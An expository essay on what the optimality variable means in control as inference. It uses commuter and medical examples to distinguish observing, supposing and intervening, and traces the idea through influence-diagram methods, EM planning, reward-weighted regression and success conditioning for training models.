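# The optimality variable in control as inference: evidence that is never observed

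## Observing, supposing and choosing

Control as inference is a way of solving decision problems with the mathematics of probability. Researchers use it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from numerical rewards, and in the older engineering field of optimal control. They start with a model of how a situation unfolds as an agent acts in it, and add a yes-or-no variable for each step, usually written O. O = 1 means "this step was optimal", and the probability that O = 1 rises with the reward. They then compute how probable each action is given that O = 1 at every step, and the agent acts on those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the version that most later work cites.

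Computer scientists and statisticians already have many methods for computing probabilities in large models, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that under this scheme every advance in those methods might be used to choose actions. Yet nobody ever observes O, and researchers disagree on how to describe it. Levine refers to O = 1 as "our evidence", while O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, write of "unobserved" optimality variables. Rawat draws O as an observed quantity in a diagram but describes the framework in the text as "computation, not statistical inference". Whether these differences are only in wording depends on what a person may do with a variable in a model, and an ordinary journey illustrates the possibilities.

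### A commuter and two roads

A commuter drives to the station by one of two roads. Out of habit, she takes the main road nine days in ten. She catches her train on 60% of the days she takes the main road and 90% of the days she takes the back road. She tells a friend that she caught the train today, and the friend tries to guess which road she took. Over 100 working days, she catches the train on 54 of her 90 main-road days and nine of her ten back-road days. Since 54 of the 63 days she catches the train are main-road days, the friend should guess the main road, with about 86% confidence.

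That is a sound answer to "which road did she probably take, given that she arrived on time?" but the wrong answer to "which road should she take?", because the back road is a much better way to catch a train.

The friend's calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule:

P(main | on time) = P(on time | main) × P(main) / P(on time) = 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.63 ≈ 0.86

The bar means "given". The 0.9 is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the news. The 0.6 is the likelihood, the probability of the news if the hypothesis holds, and the 0.86 is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation in two steps. The first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes (here the 37 late days) to zero, and the second scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor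 until they sum to one.

The calculation was a misleading guide to action because it used the commuter's habit as the prior. Suppose instead that each road starts with a probability of one half. The posterior for the back road is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, so reasoning backwards from success now favours the better road. Levine likewise starts, for simplicity, with equal probability for all actions. The starting distribution is called the action prior. It would still be odd to choose roads according to the posterior, because a commuter who took the back road on 60% of days and the main road on the rest would catch her train 78% of the time, against 90% if she always took the back road.

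### The parts of a decision problem

The general version needs a few terms. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, with everything in it that bears on what happens next: where the commuter is, how heavy the traffic is. An action is what she does there. The dynamics are the probabilities with which the world moves to its next state, given the present state and action. The reward is a number that grades a state and action for the task in hand. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one whole sequence of states and actions, from start to finish. With s for states, a for actions and π for the policy, the probability of a trajectory is a product:

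p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The agent chooses the factors marked π, while the world determines those marked p. Much of the trouble in later cases comes from calculations that adjust both.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, where "expected" means an average weighted by probability. This is closely related to expected utility theory in philosophy and economics, whose slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much the chooser values an outcome. Suppose catching the train is worth 10 to the commuter and the back road has a toll worth 2. The main road then scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the back road 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the toll rises to 4 and the traffic stays the same, the back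 road's score falls to 5 and she should stay on the main road.

A graphical model shows how variables depend on each other, with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Levine starts with a model that contains only states and actions, and notes that it "has no notion of rewards or costs". The optimality variable, O, adds this notion. At each step, Levine draws arrows to O from the state and the action. No arrow leaves O, so whether a step was optimal doesn't influence anything else in the model.

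The usual measure of how far apart two distributions over trajectories are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when p and q agree and large when p puts weight where q puts very little. Exchanging p and q generally changes the result.

### Learning it, supposing it, bringing it about

In the commuter example, the variable is "on time", and traffic on the main road is light on half of all days. The main road gets the commuter to her train on time with probability 90% in light traffic and 30% in heavy traffic, which averages to the 60% above. If she drives the main road one morning and finds the train still at the platform, she has observed the variable's value. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the traffic was light should rise from 50% to 75%. She can use this belief for any purpose, such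 as telling her husband that the road is probably clear.

Now suppose she asks herself at breakfast what the traffic will have been like if she takes the main road and catches the train. The answer is again 75%, but it gives her no reason to phone anybody. A conditional probability of this kind holds, in the encyclopedia's words, "whether or not one will actually receive E as new evidence", where E is the thing supposed. Her answer is conditional, so her belief about this morning's traffic stays at 50%.

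Bonanno's *Supposing and learning* draws a similar distinction. A person who learns that A receives reliable information that A is true, while a person who supposes that A reasons about what would be the case if A were true. There are two kinds of supposing, which *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) illustrates with the Kennedy assassination. Suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy; then someone else did. Suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy; then Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the "didn't" version one reasons as if one had learned the supposition, while in the "hadn't" version one reasons as if a small miracle had made it true, leaving the rest of history unchanged as far as possible. Conditional probability is the standard numerical rule for the "didn't" kind, and control as inference applies this rule to O.

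Eva and colleagues trace a long dispute in decision theory to this difference. Evidential decision theorists weigh an option by supposing it in the "didn't" way, and causal decision theorists by supposing it in the "hadn't" way. Both camps suppose the act and ask about the outcome, whereas in control as inference one supposes the good outcome and asks about the act.

Setting a variable differs from observing or supposing its value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather raises both. A police chief who notices that ice cream sales are low has some reason to expect less violent crime, since the weather is probably cool. If the chief causes the low sales by shutting every ice cream shop in town, they no longer give any reason to expect this. "When we condition on a variable,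 we change nothing", they write; when we intervene, we fix the value and change the system. They write an intervention as do(X = x), which amounts to erasing every arrow that points into X in the causal diagram.

The commuter can set the road, but she cannot ordinarily set "on time". Suppose, though, that a stationmaster holds the train for her every day, however late she is. Her catching it then carries no information about her route or the traffic, so the friend who hears of it goes back to giving the main road a probability of 90%. Similarly, forcing O to be 1 from outside would remove the arrows from state and action into O, and every action would keep its probability under the action prior. The calculation would then give no guidance on how to act. So a researcher who computes probable actions given O = 1 has to condition on O = 1, as if it had been learned or supposed. The agent sets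 a variable only afterwards, when it acts.

### What counts as having learned something

The encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the ordinary Bayesian rule that a person's degrees of belief ought to change "by and only by conditionalization on the new evidence received". One common argument for the rule is that anyone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Critics of the rule cite Einstein, who in 1915 became more confident in general relativity after calculating, without any new observation, that it accounted for a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. His case is a weak precedent for learning something from O by calculation alone, because astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit and no measurement of O exists.

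The rule also implies that supposing B and learning B should give the same probability for any other event, but people do not behave that way. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which Princeton undergraduates looked through decks of twenty cards, each with an animal and a coloured square, and then drew one card unseen. Some participants saw half of the card and estimated the probability of what was on the other half. Others made the same estimate after only supposing what the first half was. Those who saw it missed the true proportion by 0.09 on average, and those who supposed it missed by 0.16. In a later experiment, about the 1992 American election, participants who learned that Bill Clinton had won or lost one state gave an average probability of 0.64 that he had done the same in another. Participants who supposed it gave 0.53, hardly more than the 0.51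 from a group with no first state to consider. These results concern human psychology and don't refute the Bayesian rule as a norm, but they suggest that people treat supposing and learning differently.

A further problem bears directly on O. Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that being told U "may carry more information than just the fact that U is ...". Their best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Ruling out door 3 and rescaling the probabilities of the other two gives even odds, yet switching wins two times in three. The mistake is to ignore how the host chooses which door to open. *Safe Probability* (2016) gives a general condition for avoiding it: the possible reports must divide up the possibilities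 without overlap. The host's two possible reports, "the car is behind 1 or 2" and "the car is behind 1 or 3", fail this condition because both include door 1.

How much an observation should change someone's beliefs depends on what else they might have observed. If a station app displays "on time" every day, whether or not the train is late, a commuter who knows this should not revise her beliefs about the train when she reads it, even on days when it is true.

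### Three readings and four questions

"Given O = 1" might mean three things. It might report evidence, something that somebody has learned. Some methods do condition on success in this sense. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes one that starts from how an agent has behaved so far and conditions on the successes it actually had, and contrasts this with the "auxiliary" optimality variables of control as inference. Or O might be a notational convenience. Levine observes that one can remove the variable, attach a weight to each state and action instead, and get the same results. Or the probability of O might encode a preference, so that what looks like a claim about how likely something is records how much somebody wants it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) comes close to this reading when it says that control as inference "places value in the likelihood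 of a binary optimality variable". O can be both a convenience and a preference, since a designer can write down a preference in a notation that another designer would do without. Only the evidence reading requires a fact that someone found out.

Four questions help to tell which reading fits a given case.

O = 1 is an observation in the ordinary sense only if some procedure could have returned O = 0. A commuter can observe whether she caught her train, because if she missed it she would be standing on an empty platform. She can't learn whether the train is on time from an app that always displays "on time", because it would display the same thing if the train were late.

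We can test whether a variable matters to a decision by deleting it and checking whether any recommended action changes. If none does, the variable only helped organize the calculation. The commuter's record of which days she caught the train does matter, because without it she can't work out the 60% and the 90%, and she chooses her road less well.

Finding the train at the platform should make her more confident that traffic is light, but wanting to find it there should not. If she treated the wish as an observation, she would set off down the main road 75% confident of a clear run when the odds are only even. This is the optimism problem, in which conditioning on success makes lucky outcomes look more probable than they are.

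One test for a preference is to change only the reward, keep all the facts fixed, and see whether the answer changes. Raising the toll from 2 to 4 reversed the commuter's best choice without changing the traffic. A probability that changes with the toll in this way depends partly on a preference, but it may also depend on evidence. For example, an examiner who raises the pass mark changes who passes without changing anyone's script, but still has to read the scripts to find out who passed.

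## Utility turned into a probability in influence diagrams

Thirty years before Levine's tutorial, Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988) turned utility into the probability of a true-or-false variable, without ever needing the variable to be true. Shachter and Peot's *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (1992) treated almost the same variable as though it had been observed. The two methods recommend the same actions, so comparing them makes it easy to see what the pretended observation adds.

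### Three kinds of node

An influence diagram is a graphical model of a decision. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 1994) credits Howard and Matheson with introducing it in 1981. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) gives the example of a patient who may need heart bypass surgery. Chance nodes stand for whatever is uncertain, such as whether she has coronary artery disease or will have a heart attack. Decision nodes stand for the decision maker's choices, which in this example are whether to order an angiogram to show the state of the arteries and whether to operate. A value node holds a number for how good the outcome is, based here on the patient's years of life, her quality of life and the cost.

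Arrows into chance nodes and the value node have their usual meaning, but an arrow into a decision node shows what the decision maker will know when she chooses. In the heart example, she will know about the patient's chest pain and the result of any angiogram before she decides about surgery, but she won't know for certain whether the patient has the disease.

Solving the diagram means finding the option with the highest expected value for each decision, given each possible state of the decision maker's knowledge at that point. Analysts at first unfolded the diagram into a decision tree, with a branch for every sequence of choices and events. They worked back from the tips, averaging over chance events and taking the best branch at each decision. The tree grows very quickly as variables are added, and Shachter (1986) showed in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* how to solve the diagram without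 building a tree.

Most research on algorithms focused on belief networks, which are simpler than influence diagrams because they have only chance nodes. According to Henrion and colleagues, many AI researchers had given up on decision theory because they thought it intractable and too crude to express human knowledge. Their interest revived as the weaknesses of their own methods for handling uncertainty became clear. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, argues that researchers focused on belief networks because they had designed them from the start around explicit independence and efficient inference, a formal basis that influence diagrams lacked. By 1991, a program called HUGIN could diagnose nerve and muscle disorders in under five seconds using a network of about 1,000 nodes. For networks too complex to solve exactly, researchers had approximate methods such as random sampling.

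Cooper, who worked in medical computing at Stanford, wanted to use all of these belief-network algorithms for decisions. Solving belief networks and influence diagrams is NP-hard in both cases, so no known method is fast on every large case, and translating one problem into the other doesn't change that. But the translation means that any improvement to a belief-network algorithm also improves a method for making decisions.

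### Cooper's true-or-false value node

Cooper's worked example has three true-or-false chance variables, A, B and C. He suggests a medical version in which A is a disease, C is a finding such as a test result, and B stands for the bodily processes that connect them. A is true with probability 0.4. B is true with probability 0.8 if the patient has the disease and 0.1 if she doesn't. C is true with probability 0.7 if B is true and 0.2 if it is false. The doctor sees C, but not A or B, and chooses between two treatments. Action 1 has a utility of 4 if the patient has the disease and −1 if she doesn't. Action 2 has a utility of −3 if she has it and 7 if she doesn't.

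Suppose the doctor sees that C is true. This finding has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 in a patient with the disease, and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25 in a patient without it. By Bayes' rule,

P(A true | C true) = 0.4 × 0.60 / (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.24 / 0.39 ≈ 0.615

C is evidence in the ordinary sense, since the test could have come back negative. The expected value of Action 1 is now 0.615 × 4 − 0.385 × 1 ≈ 2.1, and that of Action 2 is −0.615 × 3 + 0.385 × 7 ≈ 0.85, so the doctor should choose Action 1.

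To get this answer from a belief-network program, Cooper has to remove the two kinds of node that a belief network lacks. He turns the decision into a chance node whose possible values are the two actions. He replaces the value node with a true-or-false node V and sets its probability by rescaling the values:

P(V true | outcome) = (v + k₂) / k₁

Here v is the value of the outcome, k₁ is the gap between the best and worst values (7 − (−3) = 10), and k₂ is the negative of the worst value (−(−3) = 3). V is therefore true with probability 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. The values 4 and −1 become probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2.

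Cooper then fixes the decision at Action 1 and has the program compute the probability that V is true, which is 0.615 × 0.7 + 0.385 × 0.2, or about 0.51. With the decision fixed at Action 2, the probability is 0.615 × 0 + 0.385 × 1, or about 0.385. Action 1 is the better choice because its probability is higher. Multiplying each probability by 10 and subtracting 3 reverses the scaling and gives back the expected values of about 2.1 and 0.85.

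The decision is now a chance node, so it needs a prior. Cooper remarks that the prior's exact value is "not critical", because he always fixes the decision before he computes anything. He never conditions on V. He compares P(V true | Action 1) with P(V true | Action 2), much as the commuter compares 60% on the main road with 90% on the back road. The probability that the patient has the disease stays at 0.615 throughout.

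The ranking is exact because the scale is linear. The probability that V is true, given an action, is an average over outcomes, and the probabilities of the outcomes sum to one. The constants therefore come out of the average:

P(V true | action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × (v + k₂) / k₁ = (expected value of the action + k₂) / k₁

Adding a constant to every action's score and dividing by a positive number keeps the actions in the same order, but a curved scale can change it. For example, a certain 5 has a higher expected value than a 40% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, 5 against 4. On a linear scale from 0 to 10, it also has the higher probability, 0.5 against 0.4. If a designer squares the rescaled values before averaging, the certain 5 scores only 0.25 and the gamble still scores 0.4, so the gamble ranks higher. Levine's tutorial uses a curved scale, the exponential.

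Decision theorists standardly interpret a utility of 0.7 on such a scale as indifference between that outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. V could be read as the result of this lottery, but the lottery is never held. The probability of V can also change when only preferences change. Suppose Action 2 is worth 12 instead of 7 to a patient without the disease. This widens the scale, so the probability of V under Action 1 falls from 0.51 to 0.34, although Action 1 and its consequences are the same. The doctor should now choose Action 2.

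### Success entered as an observation

Shachter and Peot use the same linear scale for a node they call Utility, or U, which can be 0 or 1. They give every option in a decision the same prior probability. They then replace the value node with what they call an "observed" node, in their own quotation marks, set U to 1, and compute how probable each decision is. Applied to Cooper's patient, whose finding C is true, this gives

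P(Action 1 | C true, U = 1) = 0.5 × 0.508 / (0.5 × 0.508 + 0.5 × 0.385) ≈ 0.57

The method recommends "the most likely alternative given the best possible outcome". Shachter and Peot concede that this may seem surprising, but they prove that this alternative also has the highest expected utility. When the alternatives have equal priors, their posteriors differ only through the likelihood, P(U = 1 | action), which is the probability Cooper compares.

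The proof fails without equal priors. If the prior for Action 1 is 0.4, perhaps because doctors at this hospital choose it 40% of the time, its posterior is 0.47, and the method recommends the worse treatment. The friend who guessed the commuter's road had the same problem, because the commuter usually took the main road. Cooper's comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't use the prior.

The figure of 0.57 means little by itself because it depends on where the designer sets the bottom of the scale. Setting it at −13, to leave room for worse outcomes in other patients, gives 0.52 from the same facts and preferences. Either way, the doctor should give this patient Action 1, and the proof provides no reason to give it to only 57% of patients like her.

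The advantage of conditioning is that one calculation covers every finding the doctor might see. Shachter and Peot compute the joint probability of the decision and the finding, given U = 1. For Cooper's example, the results are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C true | 0.198 | 0.150 |
| C false | 0.202 | 0.450 |

In each row, the action with the larger number is better, so the doctor should choose Action 1 if C is true and Action 2 if C is false.

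Using the table for anything else would be a mistake. Its bottom row adds up to 0.652, but the actual probability that C is false is 0.61. Setting U to 1 also changes the probability of the disease. For a patient whose finding is true, it falls from 0.615 to 0.48 when the two actions are equally likely. If the doctor then enters Action 1 as well, it rises to 0.85, because Action 1 is more likely to succeed in a patient who has the disease. A doctor who gave the patient 0.48 or 0.85 as the probability of disease would be misinforming her. Shachter writes in a later textbook chapter, *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, that "treating a variable as observed is absolute", and advises anyone unsure of a variable's value to add a separate node for the report they actually received, but nobody receives a report about U.

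Shachter and Peot avoid this misuse of the table. They read off the best action in each row, write that policy into the network, and then compute the probability that U = 1 given the policy, no longer treating U as observed. In Cooper's example, this probability is 0.648, which corresponds to an expected value of 3.48 before the doctor sees the finding.

They also show that one important family of algorithms doesn't need the rescaling. They let the node keep the original values as its "probabilities", which can then be negative and needn't sum to one, and they write V() in place of P() to mark the difference. They add that the variable "never needs to appear" explicitly. A programmer can store the values as weights where the algorithm would otherwise store the likelihood of some evidence, and get the same policy. U is therefore a convenience of notation, and the weights that replace it still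 represent the patient's or doctor's preferences.

### Several decisions and several values

With more than one decision, equal priors cause a new problem. Suppose a patient chooses a hospital, and a doctor there then chooses a treatment. At the first hospital, one of the two treatments always works, the other never does, and the doctors know which is which. At the second, either treatment works 60% of the time. If every choice starts with equal probabilities, the doctors in the model pick treatments at random, so the first hospital succeeds only half the time. Conditioning on success then gives the second hospital a posterior probability of 55%.

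Shachter and Peot avoid this by starting with the last decision. They find the best treatment at each hospital, replace the equal probabilities with that choice, and only then condition on success to compare hospitals. Treatment at the first hospital now always succeeds, and that hospital has a posterior probability of 62.5%. Cooper gets the same result by recursion. For each option in the first decision, his procedure averages over what the decision maker might learn next, assuming the best choice at every later decision. He notes that this amounts to building and solving a decision tree during the calculation, and that the general method goes back to Bellman's dynamic programming in the 1950s.

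In *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*, Zhang (1998) credits Cooper with starting this line of research and describes Shachter and Peot's method as an improvement on Cooper's work. He objects to how much computation their method requires. For the last decision, the program has to compute a joint probability over the decision and everything the decision maker has seen by then, including facts irrelevant to the choice. The network also doesn't shrink as the program works back to earlier decisions.

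Zhang's method separates out the part of the network that matters to the last decision. There, it computes each option's probability of success given the relevant information and picks the best option. It then replaces that part with a new value node that holds the best score, and moves back to the preceding decision. Zhang argues, by counting operations, that his method is at most a constant factor slower than the best direct methods and is usually faster on large diagrams. He reduced the computation partly by returning to Cooper's approach of comparing probabilities of success without conditioning on success.

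Zhang's method also allows several value nodes, such as one for each stage of a treatment. He converts each to a true-or-false node, multiplies its probability of being true by the original node's largest value, and adds up the results. Conditioning on every node being true would give a different answer, because it multiplies the probabilities. For example, a plan that scores 1 at the first stage and 0 at the second has a higher total than one that scores 0.4 at both (1 against 0.8), but a lower product (0 against 0.16). Conditioning on success at both stages would therefore rule out the better plan. Levine conditions on success at every step but avoids this failure by using the exponential of each reward as the probability of success, so that adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

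## Success recorded in trials and success imagined in plans

The friend's 86% for the main road was poor advice about which road the commuter should take, but it works better as an adjustment to her habits. If she cuts her use of the main road from 90% of days to 86%, she catches her train on about 64% of days instead of 63%. If she repeats the calculation, each time starting from her latest habits, she will take the back road on most days after six rounds.

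Her rule is

new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Bayes' rule, with the old policy as the prior, gives the probability of each action given success. A program can estimate these probabilities by acting many times, recording which attempts succeeded, and counting the actions in the successful ones. A planner that knows the dynamics can calculate them without making any attempts, by supposing that it succeeds.

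### Expectation-maximization

Researchers derived the rule from expectation-maximization (EM), which the statisticians Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977 as a way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. For example, a man with two bent coins repeatedly picks one, tosses it ten times and reports the number of heads, but never which coin he used. If we knew which coin he used each time, we could easily estimate each coin's chance of heads. We could also guess which coin he used if we knew those chances. EM starts with a guess at the chances. In the expectation step (E-step), it uses them to compute the probability that each report came from each coin. In the maximization step (M-step), it re-estimates each coin's chance of heads, dividing each report between the coins in proportion to those probabilities. Repeating the two steps never makes the reports less probable under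 the model, although EM may stop at an estimate that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

In control, the reported outcome is success, the missing information is the action that led to it, and the policy is what we fit. The E-step uses the old policy to compute the probability of each action given success, and the M-step makes those probabilities the new policy. The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example, but the purpose is to change how often success happens rather than to estimate a fixed quantity such as a coin's bias.

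Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, made this connection for the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton proposed in 1989 for problems without a sequence of states. The procedure gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total payoff. If two actions have payoffs of 6 and 3 and the learner has used them equally often, their new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Any positive payoffs can be used in place of likelihoods, even those greater than 1, because dividing by the total removes the scale.

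Many learning rules move the policy by small steps in whichever direction raises the average payoff. The relative payoff procedure can make large changes, and Dayan and Hinton used the link to EM to show circumstances in which it is still guaranteed to raise the average. With a single decision, the reason is simple. The new average payoff is the old average of the squared payoffs divided by the old average payoff, so

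new average − old average = variance of the payoffs / old average

A variance is never negative. In the example, the average rises from 4.5 to 5. This increase of 0.5 equals the variance, 2.25, divided by the original average, 4.5.

This argument doesn't require an event called success, and it doesn't justify reading 2/3 as the strength of anyone's evidence. If the designer adds 100 to both payoffs, the better action is still better by 3, but its probability falls from 2/3 to 106/209, or about 51%.

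### Toussaint and Storkey's imagined reward

In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) use EM for planning, with the dynamics and rewards known in advance. They treat the reward as a binary variable r, whose probability of being 1 is the original reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, as in Cooper's value node. Over many steps, they need the sum of the rewards, as Zhang did, whereas conditioning on r = 1 at every step would give the product.

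The sum they want to maximize is discounted, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The expected discounted sum is the policy's value, V. Toussaint and Storkey's solution is to grade only one step and to pick that step at random. Their model draws a horizon T with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, follows the policy until step T, and produces a single yes-or-no reward there. The probability of reward is then an average over horizons:

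P(r = 1) = Σ P(T) × P(r = 1 | T) = Σ (1 − γ)γᵀ × E[reward at step T] = (1 − γ)V

The policy that makes the imagined reward most probable therefore also has the highest value. With γ = 0.9, a plan that scores 1 and then 0 has a value of 1 and a probability of reward of 0.1. A plan that scores 0.4 twice has a value of 0.76 and a probability of 0.076, so the first plan ranks higher on both measures.

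*Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006), a longer account, compares the random horizon to a lifespan. The agent dies with probability 1 − γ after each step and receives its only reward at death, "going to heaven or hell". The real task may give a reward at every step, and a high reward is often followed by another. The single-reward model leaves out this correlation, but the expected sum of rewards doesn't depend on it.

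In the E-step, the planner works forwards from the start, computing the probability of each state after one step, two steps and so on. It also works backwards from the reward, computing the probability of reward from each state with a given number of steps to go. One pass in each direction covers every horizon. Averaging the backward results over the horizons gives the value of each state multiplied by (1 − γ). Ordinary planning methods also need these state values.

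Toussaint and Storkey give two versions of the M-step. The soft version, which is the rule at the start of this section, makes the new policy equal to the probability of each action given r = 1. The greedy version always chooses the action most likely to be followed by reward. It ignores how often the old policy chose that action, so it is closer to Cooper's comparison than to conditioning. With exact calculations, it produces the same policies as policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the best action in each state. Policy iteration has no variable r, so deleting r does not change the recommended actions.

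Toussaint and Storkey tested the greedy version of their EM planner on a maze of 100 by 100 squares. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, each action had a 0.2 probability of leading to a random move, and hitting a wall ended the attempt in failure. They ran five policy updates and compared the planner with policy iteration and with value iteration, which improves estimates of the states' values directly. The EM planner looked up the dynamics significantly fewer times than the other two methods, and all three found the same policy for the squares the agent was at all likely to visit. Toussaint and Storkey warn against overstating this result, because their planner saved computation by ignoring squares that the agent couldn't reach from the start in time to get to the goal, and a programmer could add a similar shortcut to the other two methods.

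A smaller maze in the longer account shows what it means to imagine success. It measures 15 by 20 squares and has three routes to the goal: a short one between two dangerous walls, one through a narrow doorway, and a long, safe one. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal with probability 0.000015, so recording one success would take about 67,000 real attempts on average. The planner conditions on success without having observed it, and after four updates the probability of reaching the goal is 0.61. Toussaint and colleagues put quotation marks around "the data" when they refer to r = 1, much as Shachter and Peot do with "observed".

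If policy iteration finds the same policies, the imagined reward needs some other justification. Toussaint and Storkey justify it by arguing that it lets them use approximate inference methods on problems too large or complicated to solve exactly. In one of their examples, positions are continuous and stronger pushes are less accurate. They approximate the agent's possible positions with bell curves, a standard technique for tracking moving objects. The resulting plan is like a golfer's, with a hard stroke towards the target followed by several gentler, more precise ones.

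### Learning from recorded attempts

Three years later, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning* (Vlassis and Toussaint, 2009) adapted the same model for a learner that doesn't know the dynamics. This learner can't calculate which trajectories probably lead to reward, so it follows its old policy, observes the rewards, and weights each trajectory by its final reward when fitting the new policy. The paper then changed the model so that earlier rewards count too, because using only the final one wastes most of the data.

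R = 1 is still rightly called "hypothetical", because nobody ever finds out whether R was 1. If a trajectory earns a reward of 0.3, the learner counts it as three tenths of a success. The learner does observe the 0.3, however, and the trajectory could have earned a different reward. Relying on observations also creates a problem that the planner doesn't face. In a simple test problem where the environment reversed the chosen action 20% of the time, the learner found the best policy in all five runs when it collected 50 trajectories per round, but it often settled on a worse one with samples as small as ten.

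Robotics researchers had already been using a similar method, reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007 by extending Dayan and Hinton's work. A robot makes a batch of attempts, and a program trains a new policy to imitate them, giving more weight to actions that led to higher total reward. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show that the exact update again multiplies the old policy's probability of each action by that action's expected return, then divides by the average return. They prove that repeating the update converges to the best policy if rewards are positive, the first policy gives every action some probability, and the program can represent any policy and knows the expected returns exactly. They also correct an earlier claim that certain nonlinear transformations of the reward, which researchers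 often use to make it positive, leave the best policy unchanged.

From 2019, researchers trained models to predict actions from the total reward that followed them, using methods such as upside-down reinforcement learning and Decision Transformers. They then gave the trained model a high total and took the actions it predicted. The abstract of the 2021 Decision Transformer paper said the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". Later work found that this holds only under strong assumptions, partly because some of the high totals in the training data were due to luck.

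Developers of language models now use a simpler form of the idea, often called rejection sampling. They let a model attempt many tasks, discard the failures, and train a model on the successes. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in three software environments for agents. The researchers kept 40,820 successful trajectories and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate them. Success here is evidence in the ordinary sense, because each attempt could have failed and many did.

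### The problem that success conditioning solves

Training on successes clearly does something useful, but it involves no explicit search for a better policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* identifies the optimization problem that it solves:

maximize Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ π(a | s) A₀(s, a)

subject to Σₛ d₊(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) I(s)

The first line measures how much better the new policy's actions are than the old policy's. The advantage A₀(s, a) is the probability of success after taking action a in state s, minus the average probability of success in s. The weight d₀(s) is the average number of times an attempt under the old policy visits s.

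The second line limits how far the policy may move. The chi-squared divergence, χ²(s), measures how far the new policy is from the old one in state s. It is the average, under the old policy, of (new probability / old probability − 1)². The "action-influence", I(s), is the variance of the success probabilities across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of their mean. The weight d₊(s) counts visits to s in successful attempts only. Other learning methods also limit the size of each update, but their designers usually have to choose the limit, whereas here it is calculated from the data.

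Suppose an agent has two actions with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and has used them equally. Success conditioning gives them new probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent's success rate rises from 0.45 to 0.5, a relative gain of one ninth. The chi-squared distance between the policies and the action-influence are also one ninth. The paper proves that this equality always holds when the gain is measured by the advantage of the new actions in each state. Exact success conditioning therefore never makes the policy worse, and a small gain means that the policy has changed little. With success probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the update raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

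The proof assumes that each attempt ends in success or failure and that success is possible from every state. The state must also include whatever the old policy based its choices on, which may mean the whole history. The new policy must match the proportions among successes exactly, as if the designer had unlimited data and a perfect imitator. For imperfect imitators, the paper shows that in tasks with deterministic dynamics, such as writing text, a shortfall of Δ in the standard measure of imitation error changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2). A shortfall of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to ten percentage points, enough to cancel the gain in the two-action example.

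Success conditioning is also slow to adopt good actions that the old policy rarely took. Suppose one action always works but the agent takes it in only 0.1% of attempts, while every other action works half the time. After the update, the agent takes the better action in 0.2% of attempts. An action that the old policy never took stays at zero probability, however good it is.

### What a record of successes is evidence for

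Suppose the agent with the two actions makes 900 attempts, 450 with each. It succeeds 270 times with the better action and 135 times with the other. A record of the successes is evidence of what this agent did when it succeeded, which was to use the better action two times in three.

Every trajectory in the file is a success, but that is not evidence that the next attempt will succeed. An agent that copies the file's proportions perfectly will succeed only half the time. When chance affects what happens after an action, some successful trajectories also involve good luck. An imitator can copy their actions but, as the paper puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

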